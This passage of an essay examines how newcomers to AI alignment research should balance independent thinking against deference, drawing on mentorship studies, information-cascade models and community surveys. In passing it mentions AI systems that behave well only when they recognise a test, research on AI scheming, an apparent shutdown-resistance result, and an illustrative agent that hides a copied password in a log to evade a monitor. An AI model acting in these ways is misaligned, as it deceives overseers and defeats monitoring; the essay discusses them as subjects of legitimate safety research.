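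A researcher who used to investigate fraud would know how embezzlers behave when they expect an audit, which could help her design tests for AI systems that behave well only when they recognise a test. But she would have to know that some AI systems do this, and what researchers have already tried. A newcomer with no unusual background gains no such advantage by avoiding the literature.

So the case for thinking first depends on another claim, that reading makes some ideas harder to think of. This is most plausible when the field is wrong about something. Someone who reads that an approach can't work will probably stop considering it, even if the reason is bad. foodforthought, a scientist from another field who commented on a post by Wentworth, described a trade-off in which amateurs lack experts' false beliefs but also their true ones, which are the majority in a healthy field. Alignment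 researchers disagree about how healthy their field is in this sense.

### The ideas that newcomers keep having

Wentworth has found that newcomers who haven't read much tend to have similar ideas, which suggests that thinking alone doesn't produce original ones. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. The helper might interpret another AI's internals, point out problems in its plans, or help people design a safer system.

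People who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Those with a background in theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior. Wentworth started with a version of this.

If his 75% is right, two randomly chosen newcomers from machine learning would both start with the AI helper more than half the time. You'd have to ask eleven newcomers to be 95% sure of hearing a different idea, and that idea would probably also be on his list.

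This is roughly what the commenter's account predicts, though it seems like evidence against it. Newcomers may be independent of the alignment field but not of each other. People who have taken the same machine learning courses know the same things, so the same solution seems obvious to all of them. People trained in theory know different things and start somewhere else.

Wentworth's evidence is his own conversations with newcomers, and he called his impressions highly subjective and tentative. He claimed both that the ideas recur and that they are bad. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disputed only the second claim. He thought the ideas were reasonable directions, but that each was an entire research topic rather than an idea for solving alignment.

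Later work supports Hubinger on at least one of them. Anthropic's 2026 method, despite its errors, has one language model describe another's activity, which is the kind of idea that Wentworth said most newcomers suggest. Many people had already thought of training one AI to interpret another. The hard and original part was finding a way to do it, which depends more on knowing how networks behave than on having a view of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

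### Getting past the first idea

Wentworth thinks it takes most newcomers about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, though he says he has very limited data. He believes they can get there much faster by looking for problems with their own plans. In one exercise, a group proposes a way to align an AI, looks for ways the plan would fail, fixes it, and then looks for flaws in the new version. People find it easier to give up a plan when they have a second or third one in mind.

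In summer 2022 Wentworth trained about a dozen people in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. They did this exercise, argued in teams, and could change projects, which most did several times. They also spent two days learning to predict Wentworth's objections to a plan, and a third day learning to predict Yudkowsky's. By the end, Wentworth thought the typical participant's project ideas were about as good as those of someone three years further along.

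That would be a remarkable gain from one summer, but there was no comparison group, and Wentworth judged the ideas himself. People who had just spent two days learning what he objects to would naturally propose ideas he objects to less, whether or not the ideas were better.

Several readers worried that absorbing other researchers' views could make people less original. Radford Neal pointed out that the field might need someone to notice that a standard objection is wrong. A newcomer who often hears a mentor dismiss ideas may stop looking for such mistakes, whereas it's easier to doubt a dismissal in a paper. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought the field had probably suffered from too many people keeping an imaginary Yudkowsky in mind and thinking in a crude version of his terms.

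Wentworth replied that he gives the people he trains very little feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He prefers that they practise with peers, whom they're more willing to question. He had asked them to build a separate "John model" so that they wouldn't confuse his opinions with their own. Sometimes, when he disagreed with a participant, the participant would answer that their John model had predicted his objection. This is some evidence that they could anticipate his view without adopting it, though he admits it doesn't quite show that they were thinking in their own terms.

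Another reader, moridinamael, feared that people abandon ideas because they might fail, when perhaps no idea is certain to work. Wentworth answered that newcomers often dismiss an objection as unlikely without asking what else it implies. Suppose one AI checks another's plans, and someone objects that both might have learned the same mistake from the same training data. Even if that mistake is unlikely, the objection applies to anything both AIs fail to notice. Wentworth expects AGI to bring surprises that nobody has listed, so he thinks a plan that fails at the first surprise is sure to fail.

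Quintin Pope thought the field dismissed ideas too quickly and often for bad reasons, because it's very hard to reason correctly without experiments. Wentworth accepted that nobody could prove such ideas hopeless, but he thought most people should drop the ones that look unlikely to work, while one or two keep looking into them. If Pope is right, learning the standard objections could make newcomers' ideas more respectable without making them better. Newcomers can guard against this by testing the objections as well as their ideas, and some objections that people could only argue about in 2022 can now be tested experimentally.

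### Scientists who leave their mentors' topics

No study has compared the originality of alignment researchers who built their own models with that of researchers who deferred to others. The closest evidence comes from studies of scientists' careers in other fields, which measure how far scientists diverge from the people who trained them.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) tested whether good mentors help their students or just attract better ones, using data on 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared mentors in groups of six, matched on 11 measures such as citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The students in the study had graduated before the prize, so they couldn't have chosen that mentor because of it.

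Students of the future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes themselves, after adjusting for other differences. They were also more likely to pioneer new topics. So a close connection with an outstanding researcher was associated with more originality, which counts against the idea that newcomers protect their originality by keeping their distance from senior people. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that students should take their mentor's tacit knowledge (know-how that's hard to write down) and use it to do something new.

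Students also did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote fewer papers with them. By the model's estimate, going from no joint papers to all joint papers would lower the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which cuts the odds by about 78%. A more typical difference, between sharing 10% and 50% of one's papers, would cut the odds by about 45%.

But the matching doesn't help much here, because it made the mentors comparable but didn't make the students who stayed close to a mentor comparable to those who left. Suppose two students have the same mentor and one is much more able. The more able student soon has ideas of her own, gets her own laboratory and finds new colleagues. She would probably have won more prizes than the other student even if she had stayed on her mentor's topic.

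In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) studied computer science, a field closer to AI safety. They sorted 3,401 computer scientists by how much each had published with their adviser in the first five years after their doctorate. An h-index of 24 means that 24 of a person's papers have at least 24 citations each.

| After the doctorate | People | Papers written with adviser during the doctorate | Mean h-index at five years | Mean citations at five years |
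|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped publishing with adviser almost at once | 1,950 | 49% | 24 | 2,311 |
| Stopped gradually | 1,155 | 61% | 22 | 1,924 |
| Kept publishing with adviser | 296 | 69% | 20 | 1,622 |

The first group did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Rosenfeld and Maksimov concluded that young computer scientists should stop working with their advisers, and "the sooner - the better".

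The table also suggests why that conclusion goes too far. As students, people in the first group were already writing half their papers without their adviser, so they may have been more capable of independent work from the start. The researchers argue that the first two groups had similar potential because their advisers were similarly successful, but students of equally successful advisers can still differ a lot. The people who kept publishing with their advisers had slightly more successful advisers. All these figures also leave out anyone who stopped publishing within five years, including people who became independent too early and failed.

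### When staying close helps

Other studies found advantages in staying closer to an adviser's research. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained in American laboratories between 1985 and 2009. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's did better at getting funding early in their careers, which the researchers attribute partly to tacit knowledge. The advantage was smaller for those with high-status advisers.

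This is compatible with the findings about prizes. A new researcher has to persuade a funder that a project will work, and it helps to resemble someone whose projects have worked. Prizes come later and go to people who did something distinctive. So someone who leaves a mentor's topic early may find it harder to get funding before they see any benefit.

Xing and colleagues found that scientists who worked at a moderate distance from their mentor's topics were cited most. Very few scientists worked only on topics their mentor had never touched, and they were slightly rarer among the most cited fifth than among scientists in general. In chemistry and neuroscience, scientists who kept writing papers with their mentor after the first five years had less impact. In those fields and in physics, scientists who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact. So success was associated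 with using what the mentor offered without continuing to depend on the mentor. These factors and several others explained only about a fifth of the differences in impact, and slightly less in physics.

Two studies are closer to the commenter's idea about unusual combinations. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied almost 19,000 researchers, many of them neuroscientists. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* reports their finding that researchers who combined the expertise of their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors tended to do well. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) measured the success of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry by how many doctoral students they later supervised. Those whose own supervisors had very different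 expertise were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

The researchers' explanation is that combining unrelated expertise often fails but sometimes produces something really new. If that's right, an unusual background makes a newcomer more likely to have original ideas but also makes their prospects more uncertain.

### A new topic isn't a new model

None of these studies measured whether scientists had their own account of why their work mattered. A student might move from interpretability to monitoring AI agents only because her mentor told her that monitoring was now more urgent. The studies would count her as independent because she had left her mentor's topic, even though she had relied on her mentor's judgment in leaving it.

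Another student might stay with interpretability and write every paper with his mentor, but come to believe that the main danger is a group of AI systems cooperating rather than one system with a hidden goal. He might then look inside networks for signs that they recognise copies of themselves. His own threat model would have led him to a new experiment, but he would still look dependent in the data.

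The measures of success have a similar problem, because citations, prizes and grants reward work that other people in a field recognise as good. If a field misunderstands its problem, the most original work may get few citations for years. This matters more in alignment than in chemistry, where a new reaction either works or doesn't. Still, the studies make it less likely that close training destroys originality, since so many original scientists had it.

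### Whether to think or read first

Hamming's advice begins with getting the problem clear, even though it sounds like a case for thinking first. For a newcomer, that probably means reading enough to explain one threat model and say what a solution would have to do. After that, the newcomer loses little by spending a few days on their own solution. Wentworth's experience suggests that the result will probably be an old idea, so it would be a mistake to spend a year on it before checking. But the newcomer will then read other people's work to find out why their own plan wouldn't succeed.

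The case for reading everything first is stronger than its critics allow, because combining facts in an unusual way requires knowing the field's facts as well as your own. The career studies also give some support to starting close to what a mentor knows. But a newcomer can keep reading indefinitely, and someone who learns every objection before trying to solve the problem may never find out which ones are weak.

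The evidence is best for alternating, though still not strong. Wentworth's participants proposed plans, attacked them and changed direction several times, and he thought their ideas improved. Successful scientists in the career studies often learned from a mentor and then moved some distance from the mentor's work. Neither finding comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people an order, and in both cases able people may have been more likely to change direction.

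The fraud investigator might read about tests that AI systems recognise as tests, then put the papers away for a few days and design a surprise audit. She could then look for the closest thing anyone has tried, ask a peer to find a way to cheat the audit, and try that on a real model. If the audit fails, she should work out whether the fault is in her design or in her picture of how AI systems behave. Wentworth suggests treating how often newcomers change projects as a rough sign that their thinking is changing, but warns that this measure will stop working if they start changing projects to look good.

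## Do independent models keep the field from converging too early?

A newcomer who never has an original idea can still help the field by judging other people's ideas independently. If a hundred researchers each work out for themselves that interpretability is the best bet, their agreement is good evidence that it is. But if 98 of them are copying the other two, their agreement is hardly evidence at all, and the field may have settled on a mistake.

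Nanda's story of Alice, Bob and Charlie describes how this could happen. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often it happens in a model where everyone is sensible and nobody cares about fitting in. Even then, the group goes wrong surprisingly often.

### How sensible people follow each other into a mistake

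Suppose researchers choose between two agendas one at a time, and one agenda is better. Each researcher has some private evidence, perhaps from a small experiment, that points to the better agenda 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier researchers' choices but not their evidence. Anyone who thinks the two agendas are equally likely to be better flips a coin.

Ann goes first and follows her evidence. Bob can tell from her choice what her evidence was. If his own agrees with it, he chooses the same agenda. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he flips a coin. That leaves three possibilities:

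- Both choose the better agenda: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 59.5%
- Both choose the worse agenda: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 19.5%
- They choose different agendas: 21%

Carol chooses next. If Ann and Bob both chose interpretability, she should choose it too, even if her own evidence points the other way. Two matching choices are about three times as likely to be right as wrong (59.5 to 19.5), while her evidence against them is only 7 to 3, so she should still think there's a 57% chance that they are right. Everyone after Carol knows that she would have chosen interpretability whatever her evidence was, so they learn nothing from her choice. They are in the same position she was, so they all choose interpretability too.

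If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol knows that their evidence cancelled out, and she and the next person start again as if they were first. This can't go on for long. The chance that ten people get through without starting a cascade is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore

19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5) = 24.7%

A group in a cascade ends up on the worse agenda about a quarter of the time, whether it has twenty members or a million. If 101 people instead each followed only their own evidence and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. A cascade group of the same size has just as much evidence, but most members never share theirs.

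Letting the best-informed person go first can make a group less accurate. Suppose Ann is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. Bob no longer has a reason to flip a coin, so he copies her, and so does everyone after him. The group is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts still do something similar. Newcomers to alignment, by contrast, usually learn what the best-known researchers think before forming their own opinions.

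### Stating an impression without acting on it

Bikhchandani and his co-authors compared this model with one in which people can see each other's evidence and choices. People in that version still copy the crowd when the crowd has better evidence. But others can see each person's evidence even when that person doesn't act on it, so if enough of it points the other way, everyone eventually switches.

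So Carol can join interpretability because Ann and Bob did, and still be useful by telling people that her own experiment pointed the other way. Acting on her evidence would lower her chance of choosing the better agenda from 57% to 43%, whereas reporting it has almost no downside for her. Aird does the same when he acts on his all-things-considered view but tells people his independent impression.

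This argument for having one's own model is weaker than it first appears, because an honest hunch would do as well if it rests on evidence the others don't have. A model helps mainly by letting Carol explain where her hunch comes from, so others can check whether they have already counted the same evidence.

It may also be enough for a few people to report what they know. Bikhchandani and his co-authors calculated how occasional public evidence affects a group whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, the group ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time. One public item per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. A little evidence can have this much effect because a crowd of a thousand may be relying on what one or two people knew. A public experiment, such as Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders, could change many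 researchers' plans for the same reason.

It also helps if people form their opinions before they hear anyone else's. If the first eleven people choose without seeing each other's choices, their majority is wrong only about 8% of the time. A supervisor can get some of this benefit by asking her students to write down what they think of a plan before she gives her own opinion.

A little stubbornness also helps, because someone who trusts their own evidence slightly too much reveals that evidence to everyone who comes later, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the 2021 survey. If everyone in Bob's position followed their own evidence instead of flipping a coin, the group would end up in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time rather than 25%.

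Real researchers publish results and argue about them, so the model exaggerates how much evidence they keep to themselves. But a newcomer's choice of which agenda to join is much like Carol's. She has only a few options, other people can see what she chose, and she seldom publishes her reasons. In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen warned that cascades get worse when people choose whom to trust by how many others already trust that person.

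### Spreading people across approaches

Even if everyone in a field correctly agreed on the most promising approach, it would often be a mistake for them all to work on it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by using X-ray photographs or by building models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them, and in Kitcher's example they still haven't solved the problem.

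In one version of his model, the chance that *n* people will succeed with a method is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly extra people bring the method closer to that limit. Suppose there are 100 chemists, X-rays have a limit of 60%, toy models have a limit of 30%, and each extra person closes about 5% of the remaining gap. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed.

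| How the chemists divide | On X-rays | On toy models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| The best division for the group | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Each person tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

The last row shows Kitcher's most surprising result, which is that selfish chemists do almost as well as the best possible plan. Suppose each chemist only wants the prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. All 100 believe that X-rays are twice as promising, but once X-rays become crowded, a chemist has a better chance with toy models. People keep moving until each person's chance is about 0.8% with either method.

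So a field can have varied work without varied beliefs. But the prize in Kitcher's example works because chemists can recognize a correct answer. Nobody can yet test whether a method will keep a superintelligent system under control, so nobody can award a prize for finding one. Alignment researchers compete instead for jobs, grants and citations, which often go to work that others in the field already value.

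Some methods also produce no results until several people are working on them. A single chemist who switches from X-rays to such a method gains nothing, so everyone may keep using X-rays. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a group of students to the new method at once. If every student insisted on being convinced first, an unpopular approach might never be properly tested.

Kitcher also discusses a theory that survived because some geologists believed it. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Du Toit may have been unreasonable to believe it on the evidence he had, but Kitcher thinks geology was better off because he did.

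### When less communication helps

Du Toit's persistence mattered because evidence for an idea tends to stop arriving once everyone has abandoned it. Carol's problem was instead that other people couldn't see her evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study groups that share all the evidence they gather but may stop gathering it too soon.

In one illustration of his model, doctors know that an old drug works half the time. A new drug works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and they don't know which. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then adjusts her opinion after seeing her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. They learn about the new drug only from patients who take it, so if everyone gives up on it after some bad luck, they will never find out that it was better.

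In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that simulated doctors who all saw each other's results agreed faster but were wrong more often than those who heard only from their neighbours in a ring. In the ring, an unlucky set of results couldn't put everyone off a new drug at once, so someone usually kept prescribing it long enough to learn how well it worked.

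Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with different parameters, at least 10,000 times for each setting. Less communication helped only if there were few doctors, each had few patients at a time, and the drugs were almost equally good. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down.

The original problem was extremely hard because doctors need about 250,000 patients to tell a success rate of 50.1% from one of 49.9% with reasonable confidence, compared with about 25 to tell 60% from 40%. Many alignment questions are more like the easier case. For example, Google DeepMind found weaknesses in sparse autoencoders without years of isolated work. It is harder to tell whether a safety method will still work on a far more capable system, and a few discouraging experiments on today's models could wrongly put everyone off an approach.

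Zollman (2025) concludes that there's no simple relationship between how a community is connected and what it comes to believe. In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he noted that strong initial opinions can also stop people from giving up an idea too early. But strong opinions combined with poor communication are worse than either alone, because people then disagree for too long. A researcher with a firm model of her own therefore has more reason than most to keep up with other people's results.

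Medical researchers gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. They had abandoned it by the middle of the twentieth century, but it later turned out to be mostly right. The usual explanation is that a large study by Palmer, a prominent specialist, found no bacteria in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines that explanation using digital analysis of texts. Whatever the cause, once most researchers thought the question was settled, few had reason to collect more evidence.

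### Variety from funders and mentors

Funders who want a variety of research agendas can pay for it. Nanda thinks basically every AI safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding, even if he thinks the idea is nonsense. He also wants each agenda to have enough people to carry it out well. Newcomers could help by joining the agenda that suits them best and deferring to the person who leads it. In his example of ten researchers who each believe something different, newcomers who picked a mentor at random would keep all ten agendas going without forming their own views.

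However, people don't pick mentors at random. Suppose ten equally good mentors start with one student each, and every newcomer picks a mentor with probability proportional to how many students that mentor already has. In the long run, the most popular mentor ends up with 29% of the students on average, and the least popular with 1%. If newcomers chose at random, each mentor would end up with about 10%. All ten mentors' agendas survive, but one may have too few people to make progress, just because few early newcomers happened to pick its mentor.

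Funders and mentors can preserve existing agendas, but someone has to come up with new ones. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models like Kitcher's and Zollman's, attributes many of the benefits of dividing up research to differences among researchers. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated a population of "mavericks" and "followers". The mavericks led the followers to produce more, and the mixture was ideal for many kinds of research. If alignment research is one of them, the field needs some people to strike out on their own and plenty of others to develop what they find.

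### How much do alignment researchers agree?

The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 disagreed about a lot. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Seven largely accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought AI would probably improve extremely fast once it could do AI research, while one thought this unlikely. The interviewer concluded that the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think.

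But the interviewer chose people partly because their opinions differed, so their disagreement isn't surprising. Nobody from MIRI took part, which probably made the disagreements look smaller. Everyone interviewed was already at least somewhat convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

One participant, Daniel Filan, worried that people's expectations were following the latest success. After AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, many people thought the first generally intelligent system would resemble it. Once language models became popular, they expected it to resemble a language model instead. Filan wondered whether they were making the same mistake again. The shift toward language models needn't have been a cascade, since everyone could see what the models could do, and people who respond sensibly to the same public evidence will often change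 their minds together.

An informal survey discussed in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that opinions vary. It asked people whom they defer to about when advanced AI will arrive. Respondents named a wider range of people than Clarke had expected, and more respondents than expected said they had their own view. Clarke suspected that some of the people named were deferring to others on the list, and that some respondents claimed to have their own view because it's cool to have one. A commenter suggested that a better title for the results might be "Who do people claim to defer to?"

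In the other survey, prominent AI safety and governance researchers estimated the chances of several kinds of catastrophe, including takeover by a superintelligent system, war, and deliberate misuse of AI. Clarke brought it up when a forum writer claimed that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views together represented the field fairly well. The writer agreed that the claim was wrong and admitted to having had only a narrow part of the field in mind. People may often overestimate how much a field's members agree because they mostly hear from the best-known ones.

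People who work on AI safety agree much more on whether AI is dangerous at all. It's hard to learn anything from this agreement, even if they all thought for themselves. Suppose 1,000 people study the question independently, 300 conclude that the risk is serious, and only those 300 join the field. Everyone in the field agrees, although most people who studied the question concluded the opposite. To correct this, the 300 would need to talk to the other 700. Encouraging the 300 to think more independently wouldn't correct it.

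### Shared funders, cities and topics

In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described a community whose members could easily end up copying each other. A small circle of donors linked to effective altruism provides much of its money. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to people and groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges. Most of the community lives in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often have friends and partners in the same offices or at the leading AI companies. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

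The article's main example of researchers crowding into one topic is interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, complained that newcomers kept reinventing their methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that some of their academic colleagues had joined in because there was free pizza, students needed advisers, and funders needed people to give grants to.

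This shows that people had reasons to choose interpretability besides thinking it the best way to reduce the risk, but not how many chose it for those reasons. Google DeepMind's change of course, announced the same week, suggests that at least some leading researchers could still change their minds about a popular topic. As the interviews show, researchers can share a funder and a city and still disagree. But they can't easily work for years on something that no funder wants to support. If most of the money comes from people with similar views, independent thinking may affect researchers' beliefs much more than their work.

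The community has some good reasons for keeping to itself. Until recently, most academics dismissed its concerns as fringe, so it had few outsiders to work with. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, when hiring for his own team, found it much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. These are reasons to work closely with friends, but they don't explain why only those friends should check the results. A group can publish its work immediately and still pay a sceptical outsider to look for mistakes afterwards.

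### Scheming AIs and signing apes

Research on scheming may be especially vulnerable to shared assumptions. An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper in which Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported that chimpanzees were using sign language to communicate much as people do. Critics who later studied the recordings argued that the animals were often just imitating their trainers or responding to cues.

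Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study AI scheming are at risk of a similar mistake. Most are sincerely worried about AI, so they may be too quick to interpret an ambiguous result as scheming. Most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors in a close community that already expects very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

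A reader could reply that people's motives don't show that their results are wrong. Nearly every new field starts with a few people who believe in it, and outsiders can repeat experiments on AI systems far more easily than they could repeat a study that required raising a chimpanzee. Insiders have also corrected alarming results, as Nanda's team did when it traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent resistance to shutdown to confusing instructions. Some people may be biased in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

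These replies make it less likely that the whole body of research is mistaken, but they don't remove the risk of bias. A researcher with her own threat model may be more prone to bias than one without, because she has a specific story in mind and will notice whatever fits it. It would help her more to agree with a sceptic, before running the experiment, on what result would count as scheming.

### How much effort is this worth?

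Nanda calls the health of the community a legitimate reason to form one's own views, but wouldn't devote more than 5% of his effort to it. Clarke replied that it was more important than that, arguing that the case for the long-term importance of AGI safety had been quite underdeveloped about two years earlier. Since then, many more people had published their own views, and the arguments had become much better developed.

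Nanda answered that the total benefit might be large, but that so many people had shared the work that each person's contribution might still be small. He also thought Clarke should have asked how much the field would lose if the people least keen on forming their own views stopped trying. Nanda guessed that a few people provide most of the benefit, and that those most willing to give up are the least likely to be among them. He wasn't confident about this, and by the end of the exchange Clarke wasn't confident either way.

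They could both be right. In the calculations about public evidence, ten items per thousand people were enough to prevent most wrong cascades, so a few contributions can help a group a lot. But each person in that model would be happy to let somebody else provide them. Working out an argument and publishing it takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. If everyone concludes that their own contribution is too small to matter, nobody will provide the ten. Expecting researchers in general to think for themselves is one way to avoid this, though it puts pressure on many people who will have little to add.

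Nanda's guess about who would give up is also open to doubt, since he nearly gave up himself.

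## What junior contributors on established projects need

Most newcomers to alignment research start by joining a project that somebody else designed, where a more experienced person supervises them. Shah calls the supervisor a research lead and the newcomer a research helper. Shah associates the lead's job more with research taste and the helper's more with research skill, which suggests that a helper can manage with a less developed model of AI risk.

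Emrik, the forum commenter who gave the example about odds, divided people by what they contribute to a community. Explorers look for new ideas, so they should try to avoid believing the same things as everyone else, and it matters little if they are wrong about questions others have already got right. Experts supply judgments that others rely on, so they need to be accurate and to avoid passing on borrowed opinions as their own. Decision-makers allocate money, work or power. Their decisions are only as good as their beliefs, so they should defer whenever someone else probably knows better.

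A research helper is closest to a decision-maker, though she doesn't quite fit any of these roles. She allocates her own working hours, and she will usually do that best by relying on what her supervisor knows. Emrik attached the condition that the advice must be detailed enough to act on, and warned that people who defer a lot may not be safe for others to defer to.

Shah and Nanda disagreed about how people acquire a model of AI risk, but they agreed that a helper can do good work on a mentor's project without such a model. Nanda also thought it was fine for would-be alignment researchers to form their views on the job or during a PhD, while doing research under a mentor.

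### Bob's choice with Alice supervising

When Bob had only Alice's word "robustness" to go on, her topic had to be 50 times as valuable as his own before he should choose it. Shah thought that working under her would probably be better still, but he didn't put a number on it. Suppose her help raises Bob's chance of valuable progress on her topic from 1% to 30%, and his chance on his own topic is still 50%. Her topic now has to be only

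50% ÷ 30% ≈ 1.7 times as valuable

The 30% is an assumption. But if Bob's chance on his own topic is really 5%, which is more plausible for a newcomer, he should join Alice even if her topic is only a sixth as valuable as his.

He gets this benefit only while Alice is around. Suppose there's an even chance that she changes jobs or becomes too busy soon after he starts, which would put him back at 1%. His overall chance is then 15.5%, so her topic has to be about 3.2 times as valuable as the one where he has a 50% chance. If he has learned enough of her reasoning to have a 10% chance without her, the figure falls to 2.5. So it makes sense for Bob to learn some of Alice's model as insurance, even if he never disagrees with any of it.

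Two things weaken the case for Bob joining Alice. First, she has to spend time supervising him. If that lowers the chance of success for her own project on the same topic from 60% to 55%, he adds 25 percentage points rather than 30. Second, she might otherwise have hired somebody else. If the next applicant would have had a 25% chance, Bob adds only five points by taking the job, and her topic would have to be ten times as valuable as his to justify it. That is too pessimistic, because the other applicant would presumably do something useful elsewhere. Still, someone with a good topic of their own may be right to turn down a popular supervisor.

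### The decisions a supervisor never sees

Of the four reasons for having a model of AI risk, choosing better problems applies least to junior contributors, because once they have chosen a supervisor, the supervisor chooses the problem.

Junior contributors still have plenty to decide on an established project. Nanda says that a researcher's sense of why the work matters, and of what is really going on, guides many small decisions and trade-offs every day. Suppose Alice is testing a monitor, a program that reads what AI agents do and flags anything suspicious. She asks Bob, a junior contributor, to insert 200 examples of bad behavior into the agents' records and count how many the monitor catches. Bob has to write the examples, and Alice won't read them all. If he is thinking of a careless agent, he might write about one that deletes the wrong folder. If he is thinking of an agent that wants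 to escape notice, he might write about one that copies a password into a dull-looking log file and retrieves it two days later. Either way, Alice learns that the monitor caught, say, 95% of the examples. If she is worried about agents that hide what they are doing, she learns almost nothing useful from the first kind of example.

Small mistakes add up. If Bob, a junior contributor to Alice's project, makes 100 choices that she never hears about, and each has a 1% chance of spoiling the result, there's a 63% chance that at least one of them does. If he understands the project well enough to halve the risk each time, the chance falls to 39%. These figures are only illustrative, since real mistakes vary in size and tend to come in groups. But Alice could easily do more good by spending an hour explaining what she's afraid of than by spending it checking a dozen of his examples.

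Most of Bob's choices have nothing to do with AI risk, though. A careful engineer from any other field could decide well how many times to repeat a test, or whether a strange number is a discovery or a bug. The choices that do depend on the threat model need only a small part of it. For example, Bob should write the same examples whether he expects AGI in five years or twenty-five. Similarly, Nanda thinks that an interpretability researcher like himself needs a view of how to make progress in interpretability, and how that might affect the risk, much more than a view of when AGI will arrive.

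*So you want to work on technical AI safety*, by the research lead of the language-model team at Timaeus, a small AI safety organisation, gives similar advice. People usually ask for a theory of change for a whole agenda, but the paper recommends one at every level. Today's experiment should help the researcher understand the project, and the project should help the agenda. If you can't trace those connections, it warns, you may be "spinning your wheels". A junior researcher can learn the higher-level connections from a supervisor, but has to work out how today's experiment helps the project, because the supervisor may not know what that experiment is.

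The same writer urges newcomers to tell others how they are thinking, including the parts they find embarrassing. A colleague who hears a bad rule of thumb can correct it right away. One who discovers it only by seeing what it led to usually has more work to do. So even a wrong model of the project helps Bob, as long as he describes it to Alice before he writes the 200 examples.

### Seeing a flaw without the power to fix it

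Junior contributors often see the first sign that a project is failing, because they read the raw results while their supervisor reads a summary. Being able to notice failure is therefore the strongest reason for them to have their own models of AI risk, though they can seldom redirect a project themselves.

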